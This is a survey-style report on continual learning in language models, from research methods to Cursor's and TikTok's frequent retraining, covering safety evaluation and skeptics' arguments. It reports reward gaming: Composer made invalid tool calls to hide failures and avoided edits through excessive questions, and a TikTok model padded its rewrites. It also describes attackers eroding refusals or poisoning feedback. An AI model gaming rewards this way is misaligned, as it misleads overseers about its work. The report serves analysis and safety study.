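The main experiment presented the 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in many different wordings. Training all the weights lowered the score on Natural Questions by 89%. Training a LoRA adapter lowered it by 71%, and training only the selected memory slots lowered it by 11%. With the memory slots, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. Each method used the optimizer (the rule for turning errors into weight changes) that suited it best, but training the memory slots also caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one.

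These percentages start from a low base, since a score of about 0.14 means the model could initially answer few of the questions. A sequence of 1,000 facts is also short. At 500 slots per fact, it could involve up to half of the million slots, so a sequence of many thousands of facts would have to overwrite some slots. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval from a database is the natural solution for facts today. They hope similar updates will eventually help models improve at tasks like coding, where it is hard to know what to retrieve.

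*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been trained, so developers can use this method without training a new model from scratch. It also finds little forgetting. In its tests, training all the weights taught the model little and severely damaged its performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

### A model that writes its own training material

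Training a model on a passage of text can teach it surprisingly little. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a set of Wikipedia passages before training on them and 33.5% after. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) raised the score after training to 47.0% with SEAL, a method in which the model learns to write better training material for itself.

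The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. Software trains a LoRA adapter on the list, and the adapted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The software tests five lists per passage this way, keeps the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more lists like it. After two rounds of 50 passages each, training on the model's own lists led to a higher score than the 46.3% reached with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

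Some of the benefit comes from having the same information in several forms. Before the model had practiced writing training material, its lists of implications led to a score of 39.7%. Prompting it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead led to 49.4%, higher than SEAL's main result. Practice then raised this to 55.6%, so it helps even when the prompt is already good.

SEAL has no protection against forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in sequence and kept retesting it on the earlier ones. Its performance on them declined gradually but did not collapse. The researchers suggest changing the reward to penalize any drop in performance on earlier passages.

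SEAL can also let a model choose how to train. In a test with abstract puzzles, a one-billion-weight Llama model picked settings such as the size of the training steps and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. After practice, 72.5% of the settings it picked led to a correct solution, up from 20%. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the team had picked them because the model could solve them with known settings.

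The method is slow because judging each piece of training material requires training the model on it and testing the result, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of practice with 50 passages required 750 of these trials and took about six hours on two high-end processors.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

A network could also protect old knowledge by changing some of its parts less often than others. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a design inspired by the brain, where activity at different frequencies seems to help with different stages of memory. In this design, several blocks replace the part of each transformer layer that stores most of what the model learned in training. Each block collects its errors for a set number of tokens and then updates its weights.

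Suppose a model has a fast block that updates every 500 tokens and a slow block that updates every 8,000. The fast block then updates 16 times for each update of the slow one. If the fast block overwrites something useful, the slow block may still have it. The design can also pass this knowledge back to the fast block, because training shapes the starting weights of both blocks. An ordinary transformer is the special case with a single block that never updates after release.

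The team converted Llama models with three and eight billion weights to this design, called Hope, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They then tested the models on sorting short texts into categories that were introduced a few at a time, so a model that forgot the early categories would do badly. The three test sets were customer requests with 150 categories, banking questions with 77, and encyclopedia entries with 70. Hope was the most accurate on all three. The competing methods included an ordinary Llama with examples in its context window and elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

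This is encouraging, but sorting texts into 150 categories is far from learning a job. In Transformer's January 2026 news article *Teaching AI to learn*, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the idea was already around and that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." Behrouz himself doubted that it would be enough.

Other research models update some of their weights on the text they are reading, which researchers call test-time training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) distinguishes "fast" weights, which change during use, from "slow" ones, which change less often. These updates are meant to help the model handle a long input. A change to the weights counts as continual learning only if it persists and remains useful after the input is gone.

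### Producing an adapter straight from a document

All of these methods need some training for each new piece of information. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second network that reads a document and outputs a LoRA adapter in less than a second.

An adapter is much smaller than the weights it modifies. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 represents a change to this table as the product of two narrow tables, which together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, about 0.4% of the original number. This small size makes it practical for a network to output the whole adapter.

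The second network was trained on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them. The original model answered each question with the text in its context window, and the adapted model had to assign the same probabilities to the answer without the text. This is a kind of distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model, except that the student has the adapter. The second network has 309 million weights, and the main tests used Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion.

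Given a new passage as an adapter, Gemma reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context window. Conventional training took about 40 seconds per passage even with access to the actual test question, and more than 100 seconds when it had to generate practice questions first. For longer documents, the second network makes an adapter for each part and joins them together. This method reached about 85% of the score with the text in the window on one set of long documents, but only around half on two others.

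Charakorn and colleagues measured whether an adapter interferes with unrelated questions, though they did not test a sequence of documents. They made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked Gemma the usual questions about passages it hadn't seen. Gemma scored 0.096 with the adapter and 0.201 with the same sentence in the context window. An adapter made from a book chapter lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.126. The second network was trained only on questions about the text in the adapter, so it may have learned to treat every question as one about that text.

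Removing the adapter undoes the damage, since the original weights never change. But keeping what the model learned from many documents would require either many adapters and a way to choose among them, or a single adapter that grows with every document.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same approach to a much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. It converts documents of up to 4,096 tokens into adapters that help the model reproduce the text. When given the correct preceding text, the adapted model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. Reproducing a document is easier than using it to answer questions, and *Internalizer* describes the result as a basis for further work rather than a finished model.

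### Dividing the learning between text and weights

If training has to put everything into the weights, they also end up storing details that matter only for one task. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) put some of these details in the prompt instead. They call the prompts "fast weights", but the prompts are ordinary text, and changing them does not change the model's weights.

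The method alternates between improving the prompts and training the weights. First, the model attempts some problems with several candidate prompts. A separate model, GPT-5.2, reads the failed attempts and suggests small changes to the wording, such as a reminder not to invent numbers when a calculation gets long. The software keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then trains the weights for six steps, with the attempts divided among these prompts, and the cycle repeats.

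The team compared this with reinforcement learning alone, mostly using Qwen3-8B. Their method reached the same accuracy in a third as many training steps on two tasks, predicting a program's output and finding the articles needed to check a claim. On mathematics it needed 1.4 times fewer steps. It also reached higher final scores on all three tasks. Even counting the extra attempts needed to improve the prompts, the method used 51% fewer attempts on the first two tasks and 16% fewer on mathematics. The saving in time was smaller. On the program task, each step took about twice as long, so training with a third as many steps was only about 1.5 times as fast.

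The trained model also drifted less from the original. For the same accuracy, its token probabilities were up to 70% closer to the original model's than with reinforcement learning alone, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. On mathematics there was no clear difference.

The paper's own test of several tasks in sequence doesn't support the abstract's link between the smaller drift and less catastrophic forgetting. A model trained for 200 steps on each of three tasks in turn: checking claims, predicting program output, and answering physics questions. At the end, all the methods, including plain reinforcement learning, still scored between 44% and 46% on checking claims.

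The methods differed in how well they learned the next task. During its 200 steps on the program task, plain reinforcement learning improved only from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%. Neither replaying earlier material nor penalizing drift from the original model helped. Rewriting the prompt once at the start of each task brought the final score to 34.2%, so most of the benefit came from a suitable prompt. With the tasks in a different order, the combined method again had the higher average, 53.1% to 48.8%, though plain reinforcement learning did better on the last task.

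Researchers say a network has lost plasticity when it can no longer learn new things. In another test, Tiwari and colleagues first trained the model on mathematics, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach it to check claims. When the mathematics training had also used ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy at checking claims fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. After mathematics training with the combined method, the model learned to check claims almost as well as a fresh model did.

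The combined method makes the weights depend on the prompt. On the program task, the trained weights scored 43.1% with their own prompt but only 25.1% without it, whereas plain reinforcement learning scored 38.1% with no special prompt. The team also tried to distill the benefit of a good prompt into the weights, but this leveled off well below the combined method, so for this model some of the know-how worked better in the prompt than in the weights.

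### Writing between the rounding steps

Companies and regulators may test a particular model file and then depend on that exact file, so any later change to the weights is a problem. *In-Cell Learning* describes a way to add knowledge while keeping the original file recoverable. It works for models compressed to four bits per weight, which means each weight is rounded to one of 16 levels.

Suppose one of the levels is 0.30, and every value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to it. Training may move the weight anywhere within this interval, which the paper calls a cell. Rounding all the weights again then gives back exactly the released file. The formula for each weight is

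new weight = released weight + M · tanh(u),

where M is the distance the weight may move, here 0.05, and u is a number that training can change freely. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell. The changes go into a separate file, and subtracting them restores the original model.

In experiments with 1,000 to 10,000 facts, training used only about 1% of the space in the cells. Ten compressed versions of models from two families learned between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts.

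When the model learned several sets of facts in sequence, it forgot most of the first set. After five later updates, it retained 19.3% of what it had learned from that set. Replaying a sample of the earlier material with each update raised retention to 84.8%. Even with replay, a model that learned all 3,000 facts in sequence recalled 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for a model that trained on them all at once.

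The space in the cells also runs out. Each update uses a roughly constant fraction of what remains, so in most of the small-model experiments the model could learn only about two or three times as much in total as it learned from the first set. A developer can make more room by rounding the updated weights to a new four-bit file and starting again from there. But this changes the released file, which gives up the method's main benefit until someone has tested the new file.

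The longest test used six sets of facts, with replay throughout and a new file after every second set. A model with eight billion weights kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set, but it was losing plasticity, learning less and less from new sets. In one run, it recalled 76.1% of the first set right after learning it, but only 37.6% of the last.

The model also got worse at other tasks. Over a full cycle of updates, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking a plausible ending to a passage, fell by 13.7 points. It had already fallen by 8.2 points after the first set of facts. Scores on three other tests of reasoning and common sense fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. These are large losses for adding a few thousand facts, which a small database could store without harming the model's other abilities.

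The guarantee about the file is only that the original model can always be recovered. Users get answers from the updated model, which can behave differently, and *In-Cell Learning* explicitly does not claim that tests of the released model also apply to it.

### Do the weights of frontier models change during use?

In January 2026, Transformer reported that the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones, are frozen after release. Telling a model it did a good job doesn't change its weights, and neither do the memory features of Claude and ChatGPT.

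Some customers can get their own added weights, such as companies that use LoRA to adapt Google's Gemini models through its Vertex AI service. The customer has to request a separate round of training, and the added weights don't keep changing as people use the model. A company can also frequently retrain a whole product on what its users do, which changes the weights for everyone at once.

Developers keep the weights fixed partly by choice, and they would still have good reasons to be careful if better methods solved the problem of forgetting. If each conversation could change a model that everyone uses, people could deliberately teach it racist views. Transformer also reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.

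### Scientific obstacles and the cost of separate weights

Forgetting is still a scientific problem, but no longer the only one, or always the worst. With eight billion weights and plenty of replay, the model in *In-Cell Learning* kept nearly everything it had learned from earlier sets, but its ability to learn from new ones fell by half. A model that learned on the job for a year would need to avoid both problems over thousands of updates. None of these experiments comes close to that length, except perhaps the one with 1,000 trivia facts, each a single sentence.

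Nobody has a reliable way for a model to decide what to learn, either. In all of these experiments, people chose the material. SEAL needs questions and answers for each passage to distinguish good training material from bad. A deployed model would also encounter jokes, mistakes and lies, and would have to judge what should change its weights.

The usual training signals don't reliably show whether a model has learned new knowledge. *In-Cell Learning* describes an attempt to teach a model eight Python libraries. The model's score rose by 10.7 points on libraries it knew little about, but by only 2.7 on the one it already knew best, even though the training error fell as usual. A system that monitored only the training error would have counted this as a success.

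A deployed model would also have to learn from very few examples, since a customer might correct it only once. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models need to see a fact hundreds of times to store it efficiently. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by rewording each fact many times, and SEAL trains the model to produce useful variations itself. These solutions are reasonable for facts, but it is less clear how to turn a single correction into a skill. After the training on Python libraries, models could pick the right parameter names more often than chance, but *In-Cell Learning* leaves open whether they could write working programs with those libraries.

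Giving each user separate weights is an engineering problem whose size depends on how much of the model has to change. A full copy of a model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes 16 gigabytes, so copies for a million users would take 16 petabytes. An adapter with 0.4% as many weights would take about 60 megabytes, or 60 terabytes for a million users. The data center could still run the shared weights for many users at once, but it would have to load each user's adapter and do some extra computation. This would be more expensive than loading a page of notes, but it doesn't look prohibitive for a paid service.

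*Internalizer* could make it easier to replace the adapters when a new model comes out, because most of its network works with different models and only thin layers at either end have to change. It could then process a user's documents again to produce adapters for the new model. The company would have to keep those documents, so it would still need a store outside the weights.

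## Retraining a deployed product on its users' behavior

The company behind the coding tool Cursor has trained its models on users' reactions and released new weights as often as several times a day. This shows that a commercial product can keep learning after release. But this differs in important ways from a person learning a job, because the learning goes into one model that all users share.

### Learning when to make a suggestion

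Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and if it is confident enough, Cursor shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting. By 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competitor to Cursor, had added a small separate filter to limit them. The filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to teach the Tab model itself when to suggest nothing.

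In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

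The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. In the same situations, the new one would make 79, and users would still accept about 30. Unwanted suggestions would drop from 70 to about 49, so most of the benefit seems to come from interrupting people less.

### Why the data has to come from the current version

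The training method adjusts the weights in the direction given by

average of (reward × ∇ log π(suggestion)).

Here π(suggestion) is the probability that the model makes a particular suggestion, and ∇ log π lists how to change each weight to make that suggestion more likely. The formula is correct only if the average is over suggestions from the model being trained. After an update, the recorded suggestions come from an older model.

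Suppose users reject many suggestions because they are too long, and the first update makes suggestions shorter. If training continues with the same records, the old rejections cause the next update to shorten suggestions again, even if users would now be happy with the length. To find out whether they are, Cursor has to release the new version and record how people react. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

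### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that training on real use avoids this problem.

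Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version. Software converts their reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest. Composer 2.5 followed Composer 2 in May, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributed the improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Training on real use seems to have refined a model that got most of its ability from other sources.

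SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build in November, but Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept Cursor's agent scaffold.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two ways to protect its reward without doing better work. The first arose because Cursor initially discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from lowering its reward. The engineers corrected this by including invalid tool calls as negative examples.

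Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often helpful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the model asked more and more while editing less and less. The engineers noticed the decline in editing while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in real use than in a simulation, because users notice when they don't get what they want. This argument holds for obvious failures. But if a user accepts code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, the model is still rewarded for writing it.

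### What an employee would have learned

Suppose a developer tells Composer on Monday that her team records prices in cents, not dollars. A new employee would still remember this on Tuesday after hearing it once. For Composer, the correction becomes a tiny part of a batch of billions of tokens, and training uses only the reward that software derives from it. By Tuesday the weights have changed for every user, but the copy of the model she corrected has kept nothing of its own, so the model is probably no more likely to use cents in her project unless the scaffold has saved a note.

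The employee can also decide that the rule is worth remembering and applies only to this team. At Cursor, engineers decide which reactions count as good or bad, when to train, and whether to release the retrained model.

More data wouldn't solve the developer's problem. Suppose 60% of teams use cents and 40% use dollars, and nothing in the context window shows which a team prefers. With the simplified Tab reward, suggesting cents earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 on average, while suggesting dollars earns 0.15. A shared model therefore does best by suggesting cents to everyone, and 40% of teams will have to keep correcting it.

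Shared learning does have an advantage over an employee's experience, since someone who installs Cursor today immediately benefits from millions of other people's reactions. Whether to call it continual learning is partly a matter of definition. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues include systems that update one central model, but exclude new versions released by a provider because these don't adapt continuously and autonomously. Cursor's method is a borderline case because the updates are very frequent but people run the process.

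Individual learning would give each user separate weights or other trainable numbers. The system in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores what it learns about a user in about 32,000 numbers, which it can update from new feedback without changing the shared weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 64 kilobytes per user, or 64 gigabytes for a million users, roughly a thousandth of the space needed for the LoRA adapters in the earlier estimate. Updating only these numbers worked well for users with a long history, but for users with little history, also updating some of the shared parts could help more. The test used feedback in chronological order but a fixed set of questions, so it was still far from a real job.

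Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Such a version could learn to use cents if the whole organization did, but all the employees would still share the same weights.

### Weekly retraining at TikTok

The most detailed account of another such system comes from TikTok. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with seven billion weights that rewrites search queries on a video platform. For example, if someone watches a video about baking bread and then searches for "starter", the model might rewrite the query as "sourdough starter".

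The team retrained the model every week for more than five months, each time starting from the version in use. For each query, the model writes several candidate rewrites. A separate model, which the search engine already uses to rank videos, then scores how well each rewrite matches the videos people clicked on and those they ignored. The reward is roughly the average score for the clicked videos divided by the average for the ignored ones. Unlike Cursor, TikTok doesn't need to release a version every few hours to get fresh data, because the ranking model can score new rewrites without anyone seeing them.

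A new version replaces the old one only if it passes an automatic test on the following week's records. Three measures related to the reward must all improve, and four others, including the length of the rewrites, must stay within set limits. Of 20 candidates, 16 passed. Three of the four that failed would have passed a test of the reward alone.

The other measures had already proved useful in a pilot, when the rewrites kept getting longer as the reward rose. The model had learned to hedge, and the reward didn't penalize rewrites that were cut off at the length limit. The team added a penalty for both. In a comparison using the same week of data, the penalty reduced the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. All three reward measures also improved.

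After the system launched, users who got rewrites changed their queries significantly less often. The ranking uses the rewritten query alongside the original, so a bad version can do only limited damage. The system's job is much narrower than Composer's, but it shows that frequent retraining can work for months with an automatic check on each version.

Evidence from other systems is weaker. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes continuously updating NeuralOS, a model that generates the screen of a simulated computer, with 746 recordings of real use collected over 14 days. The model got visibly better at common tasks such as using a web browser. Aigazine reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 had a weekly cycle of collecting feedback, learning and testing in early 2026, but the report is a short news item about a trading contest and is weak evidence that the weights changed every week.

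### When safety tests go out of date

A developer can have good reasons to keep the weights fixed even if updating them works. Fazl Barez explains one in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Before release, testers check whether a model will help someone write malware or build a biological weapon. Their results describe the weights they tested, so if the weights keep changing during deployment, the results gradually stop describing the model people are using.

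Barez gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. It becomes better at exploiting software vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them also have legitimate reasons. If the model learns from user satisfaction, it will refuse less often. The feedback can't correct this, because a criminal who gets working malware is also satisfied, and the victims aren't among the users giving feedback on the conversation.

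The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that safety training currently has the advantage of coming last. If a model keeps learning after release, later updates can weaken what safety training taught it, because catastrophic forgetting can affect refusals as well as facts.

Developers with short release cycles can still test every version, as Cursor and TikTok do, and their users get a model with fixed weights between releases. Barez himself distinguishes separate, tested updates from learning that continues during use. For a shared model, testing every version addresses much of the problem. A five-hour cycle requires about five rounds of testing a day, which software can handle.

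But a five-hour cycle leaves no time for specialists to spend weeks probing a model for dangerous abilities, or for a government institute to repeat its tests. Small changes can also add up. Suppose the refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 0.2 percentage points with each new version. A test with 1,000 requests has a margin of error of up to about three points, so it can't reliably detect the change from one version to the next. After 100 versions, which would take three weeks at Cursor's pace, the refusal rate would be 20 points lower. Comparing every version with the original release as well as the previous one would reveal the decline. Barez similarly suggests requiring a new full evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state.

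Testing every version is much harder if each user has separate weights. With a million users, one update a day and an hour-long test, the developer would need a million hours of testing every day. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running such systems through long simulated histories before release and training monitors to predict how they will change. They acknowledge that the predictions could fail if small differences in experience lead to very different behavior. Fixed weights don't completely solve this problem, because saved notes can also change how a system behaves from one session to the next.

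### Manipulation and private data

Users can also teach a model bad behavior on purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who asks a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken a model's refusals. If each user's copy learns separately, the damage might stay in the attacker's copy. Changing a shared model takes more effort but affects every user.

A large user base offers little protection against fake feedback on a narrow topic. If an attacker adds 100,000 fake interactions to the 400 million real ones in a day, the fakes make up 0.025% of the total. But if they all involve an obscure software library that gets 1,000 real interactions a day, they make up 99% of the feedback on that library and could teach the model to recommend unsafe code for it.

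Private data is another reason for caution. Suppose a company discovers that its confidential code was in last month's training data. It can delete a document or a saved note, but Barez points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove something from a model's weights. The developer could retrain from an earlier version without that code, which would mean redoing a month of updates for everyone. Training on rewards probably stores less of a user's text than training the model to reproduce it, but it could still reinforce an answer that quotes confidential code. Learning separately for each user makes deletion easier if the shared weights stay fixed, because the developer can delete the numbers learned for one user without affecting anyone else.

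Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy and deliberate manipulation among the problems teams need to solve before routinely letting a deployed model change its own weights. It predicts that systems that revise their notes and instructions will spread first, because people can inspect and reverse those changes.

Some researchers think this caution sacrifices too much performance. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that an agent loses performance indefinitely if it gets useful feedback but has to wait for people to decide when to update it. This argument is most convincing when the feedback reliably measures what people want. Composer's feedback didn't always measure that, and if engineers hadn't corrected the reward, the model could have kept making broken tool calls to avoid a penalty.

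## What skeptics of dangerous AI infer from these gaps

Cursor's model learns from everyone who uses it, but a developer who corrects it one day can't expect it to retain the correction the next. Several prominent critics of language models see gaps like this as a sign that today's AI is much further from human ability than its test scores suggest. They argue that powerful AI will take longer to arrive or will need a different design. Most of them don't claim that AI is safe, but other people use their arguments as reasons not to worry.

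A function missing from a model's weights could support three conclusions: that the model alone is limited, that the whole system is limited, or that people can inspect the parts outside the model and intervene there. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. For example, a model that can't recall last week's work without a notes file is clearly limited, but the system that includes the file may not be.

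### Patel's argument from learning on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models when he published his doubts about the models in June. He rated their work five out of ten at tidying up transcripts, choosing clips to post online and helping write essays, but he was more bothered that they didn't improve. When he wrote an essay with a model and kept replacing its bad paragraphs, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but by the end of the session it had lost everything it had picked up about his style.

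He argues from four premises:

- People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and keep finding small improvements. Raw intelligence matters less.
- A released model can't do this. Users can keep changing its instructions, but the result is nothing like an employee's progress.
- Written notes are a poor substitute outside software engineering. Nobody could teach the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student a page of instructions.
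- There is no obvious way to add this kind of learning to language models within a few years.

He concluded that models would automate many tasks but couldn't work as employees, so AI that transforms the economy was further off than many researchers expected. He thought that if all progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

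The premise about why people are useful is open to doubt. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that models usually fall short for other reasons. At the time, agents couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, typically because they planned badly or got confused. Greenblatt also thought that models differed from people only in degree. They were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but they were improving at both.

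The saxophone example is persuasive for skills that depend on practice, though notes worked well for crafting sequences in Minecraft. The 25% figure can't be checked because progress didn't stop.

AI could still be dangerous even if all four premises are true. Patel thought a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 was plausible and worth preparing for. He also expected that a model able to learn on the job would combine what all its copies learned, and might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in its design.

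### How Patel changed his forecast

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent. He defined AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs.

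One of Patel's examples came from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a training program for every small task in every laboratory.

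But companies can have good reasons to train models on common tools even if models could learn them on the job, since it is cheaper to teach browser use once for everyone. Patel accepted this for browsers but argued that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. He more firmly rejected another way out of the dilemma, in which models with narrow training automate AI research and then work out how to make models that learn. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could do this.

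In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He was impressed that models, which could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, had since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organization that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. He argues that AI research suits current models because an experiment can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient.

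Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, but he no longer infers from this gap that advanced AI is far off. A commenter on the June 2025 essay, who helped write the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, had already disputed that inference. The commenter agreed with most of the essay but expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research.

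Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, argues that most of the work is defining a measure of progress that a model can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Since the video game test measures learning directly, automated researchers could work on the missing function itself. This reply is weaker for jobs like video editing, where it can take months to find out whether someone has learned what an audience likes.

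His new forecast may be wrong too. But he has based two very different forecasts on the same gap within a year and a half, so we can infer little from the gap alone about when AI could become dangerous.

### Byrnes on imitating a learner

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a narrower, more technical argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He starts with a program that learned to play Atari games. It began with random weights and adjusted them as it played, so it kept improving without ever seeing an expert play.

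Suppose we record the program's first million rounds of practice and train a transformer to predict its moves. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes argues that the transformer won't keep improving over the next ten million moves the way the original program would.

An ideal predictor that could consider every possible computer program would eventually find the learning program and run it, but a transformer can only settle on the closest match among the calculations its layers can perform. It would have to reproduce what the learning program does by changing its weights millions of times, using only fixed weights and the temporary numbers inside each forward pass. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up is to run it with real weight updates, and doing that is no longer imitation.

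He concludes that a frozen model can imitate a person who has taken a month of lessons in a known branch of mathematics, but not someone who spends years developing a new field. He accepts that a model can imitate a few updates within its context window, so the limit matters for long periods of learning but hardly at all for learning that lasts a minute.

Byrnes thinks a chain of thought is not enough to get around this. He imagines a model whose training data contained no linear algebra. The model gets a textbook on the subject in its context window and has to solve problems that go beyond the book. In each forward pass, it has a limited number of layers in which to make sense of matrices, then matrix multiplication, then the concepts built on multiplication. It also has to make sense of its own written reasoning from scratch in the next pass.

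This claim involves both sequential steps and storage, and a rough calculation helps to separate them. Suppose the game-playing program is a five-layer network and each update takes ten sequential steps, five forward and five back. A million updates then take ten million steps, which a 100-layer transformer performs in 100,000 tokens, so a long chain of thought can provide enough steps. But if each token carries at most 17 bits, the text holds at most 1.7 million bits, while a network with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million. The text is therefore too short to record the weights even once. The transformer also stores temporary numbers for each token, but its early layers can't read what its late layers worked out earlier, except through the text.

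This supports Byrnes on exact imitation, but it doesn't rule out that the model could write down a good strategy in a few pages without reproducing the weights. Byrnes accepts that a model with a long enough context could in principle carry out any computation, and his prediction is about what training will achieve in practice. One commenter argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one doesn't help. Byrnes doubts this, but neither has decisive evidence, because nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. One of Patel's suggested measures of AI progress is a similar test of whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

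Some published experiments appear to show models learning how to learn by imitation. Byrnes objects that the models may simply have copied the best strategy they saw. Someone who watches a friend find a monster's weak point after 20 attempts can beat it in two because they know the weak point, not because they have learned how to learn. He proposes a good test, which is to end the training recordings while the original program is still improving and see whether the imitator gets better than anything in them. In a toy version by another commenter, a small recurrent network learned to imitate 50 rounds of a simple method for choosing between slot machines and kept learning until round 100, a much smaller scale than a million updates to a large network.

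The post's argument covers models that learn by imitation, but commercial models also go through reinforcement learning. In the comments, Byrnes extends his claim to those models with a briefer argument. Both arguments concern only the bare model with frozen weights. They no longer apply if someone adds software that updates the weights, and he expects that someone will eventually write software that does this well. He explicitly warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

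### Marcus and Sutton on what to build instead

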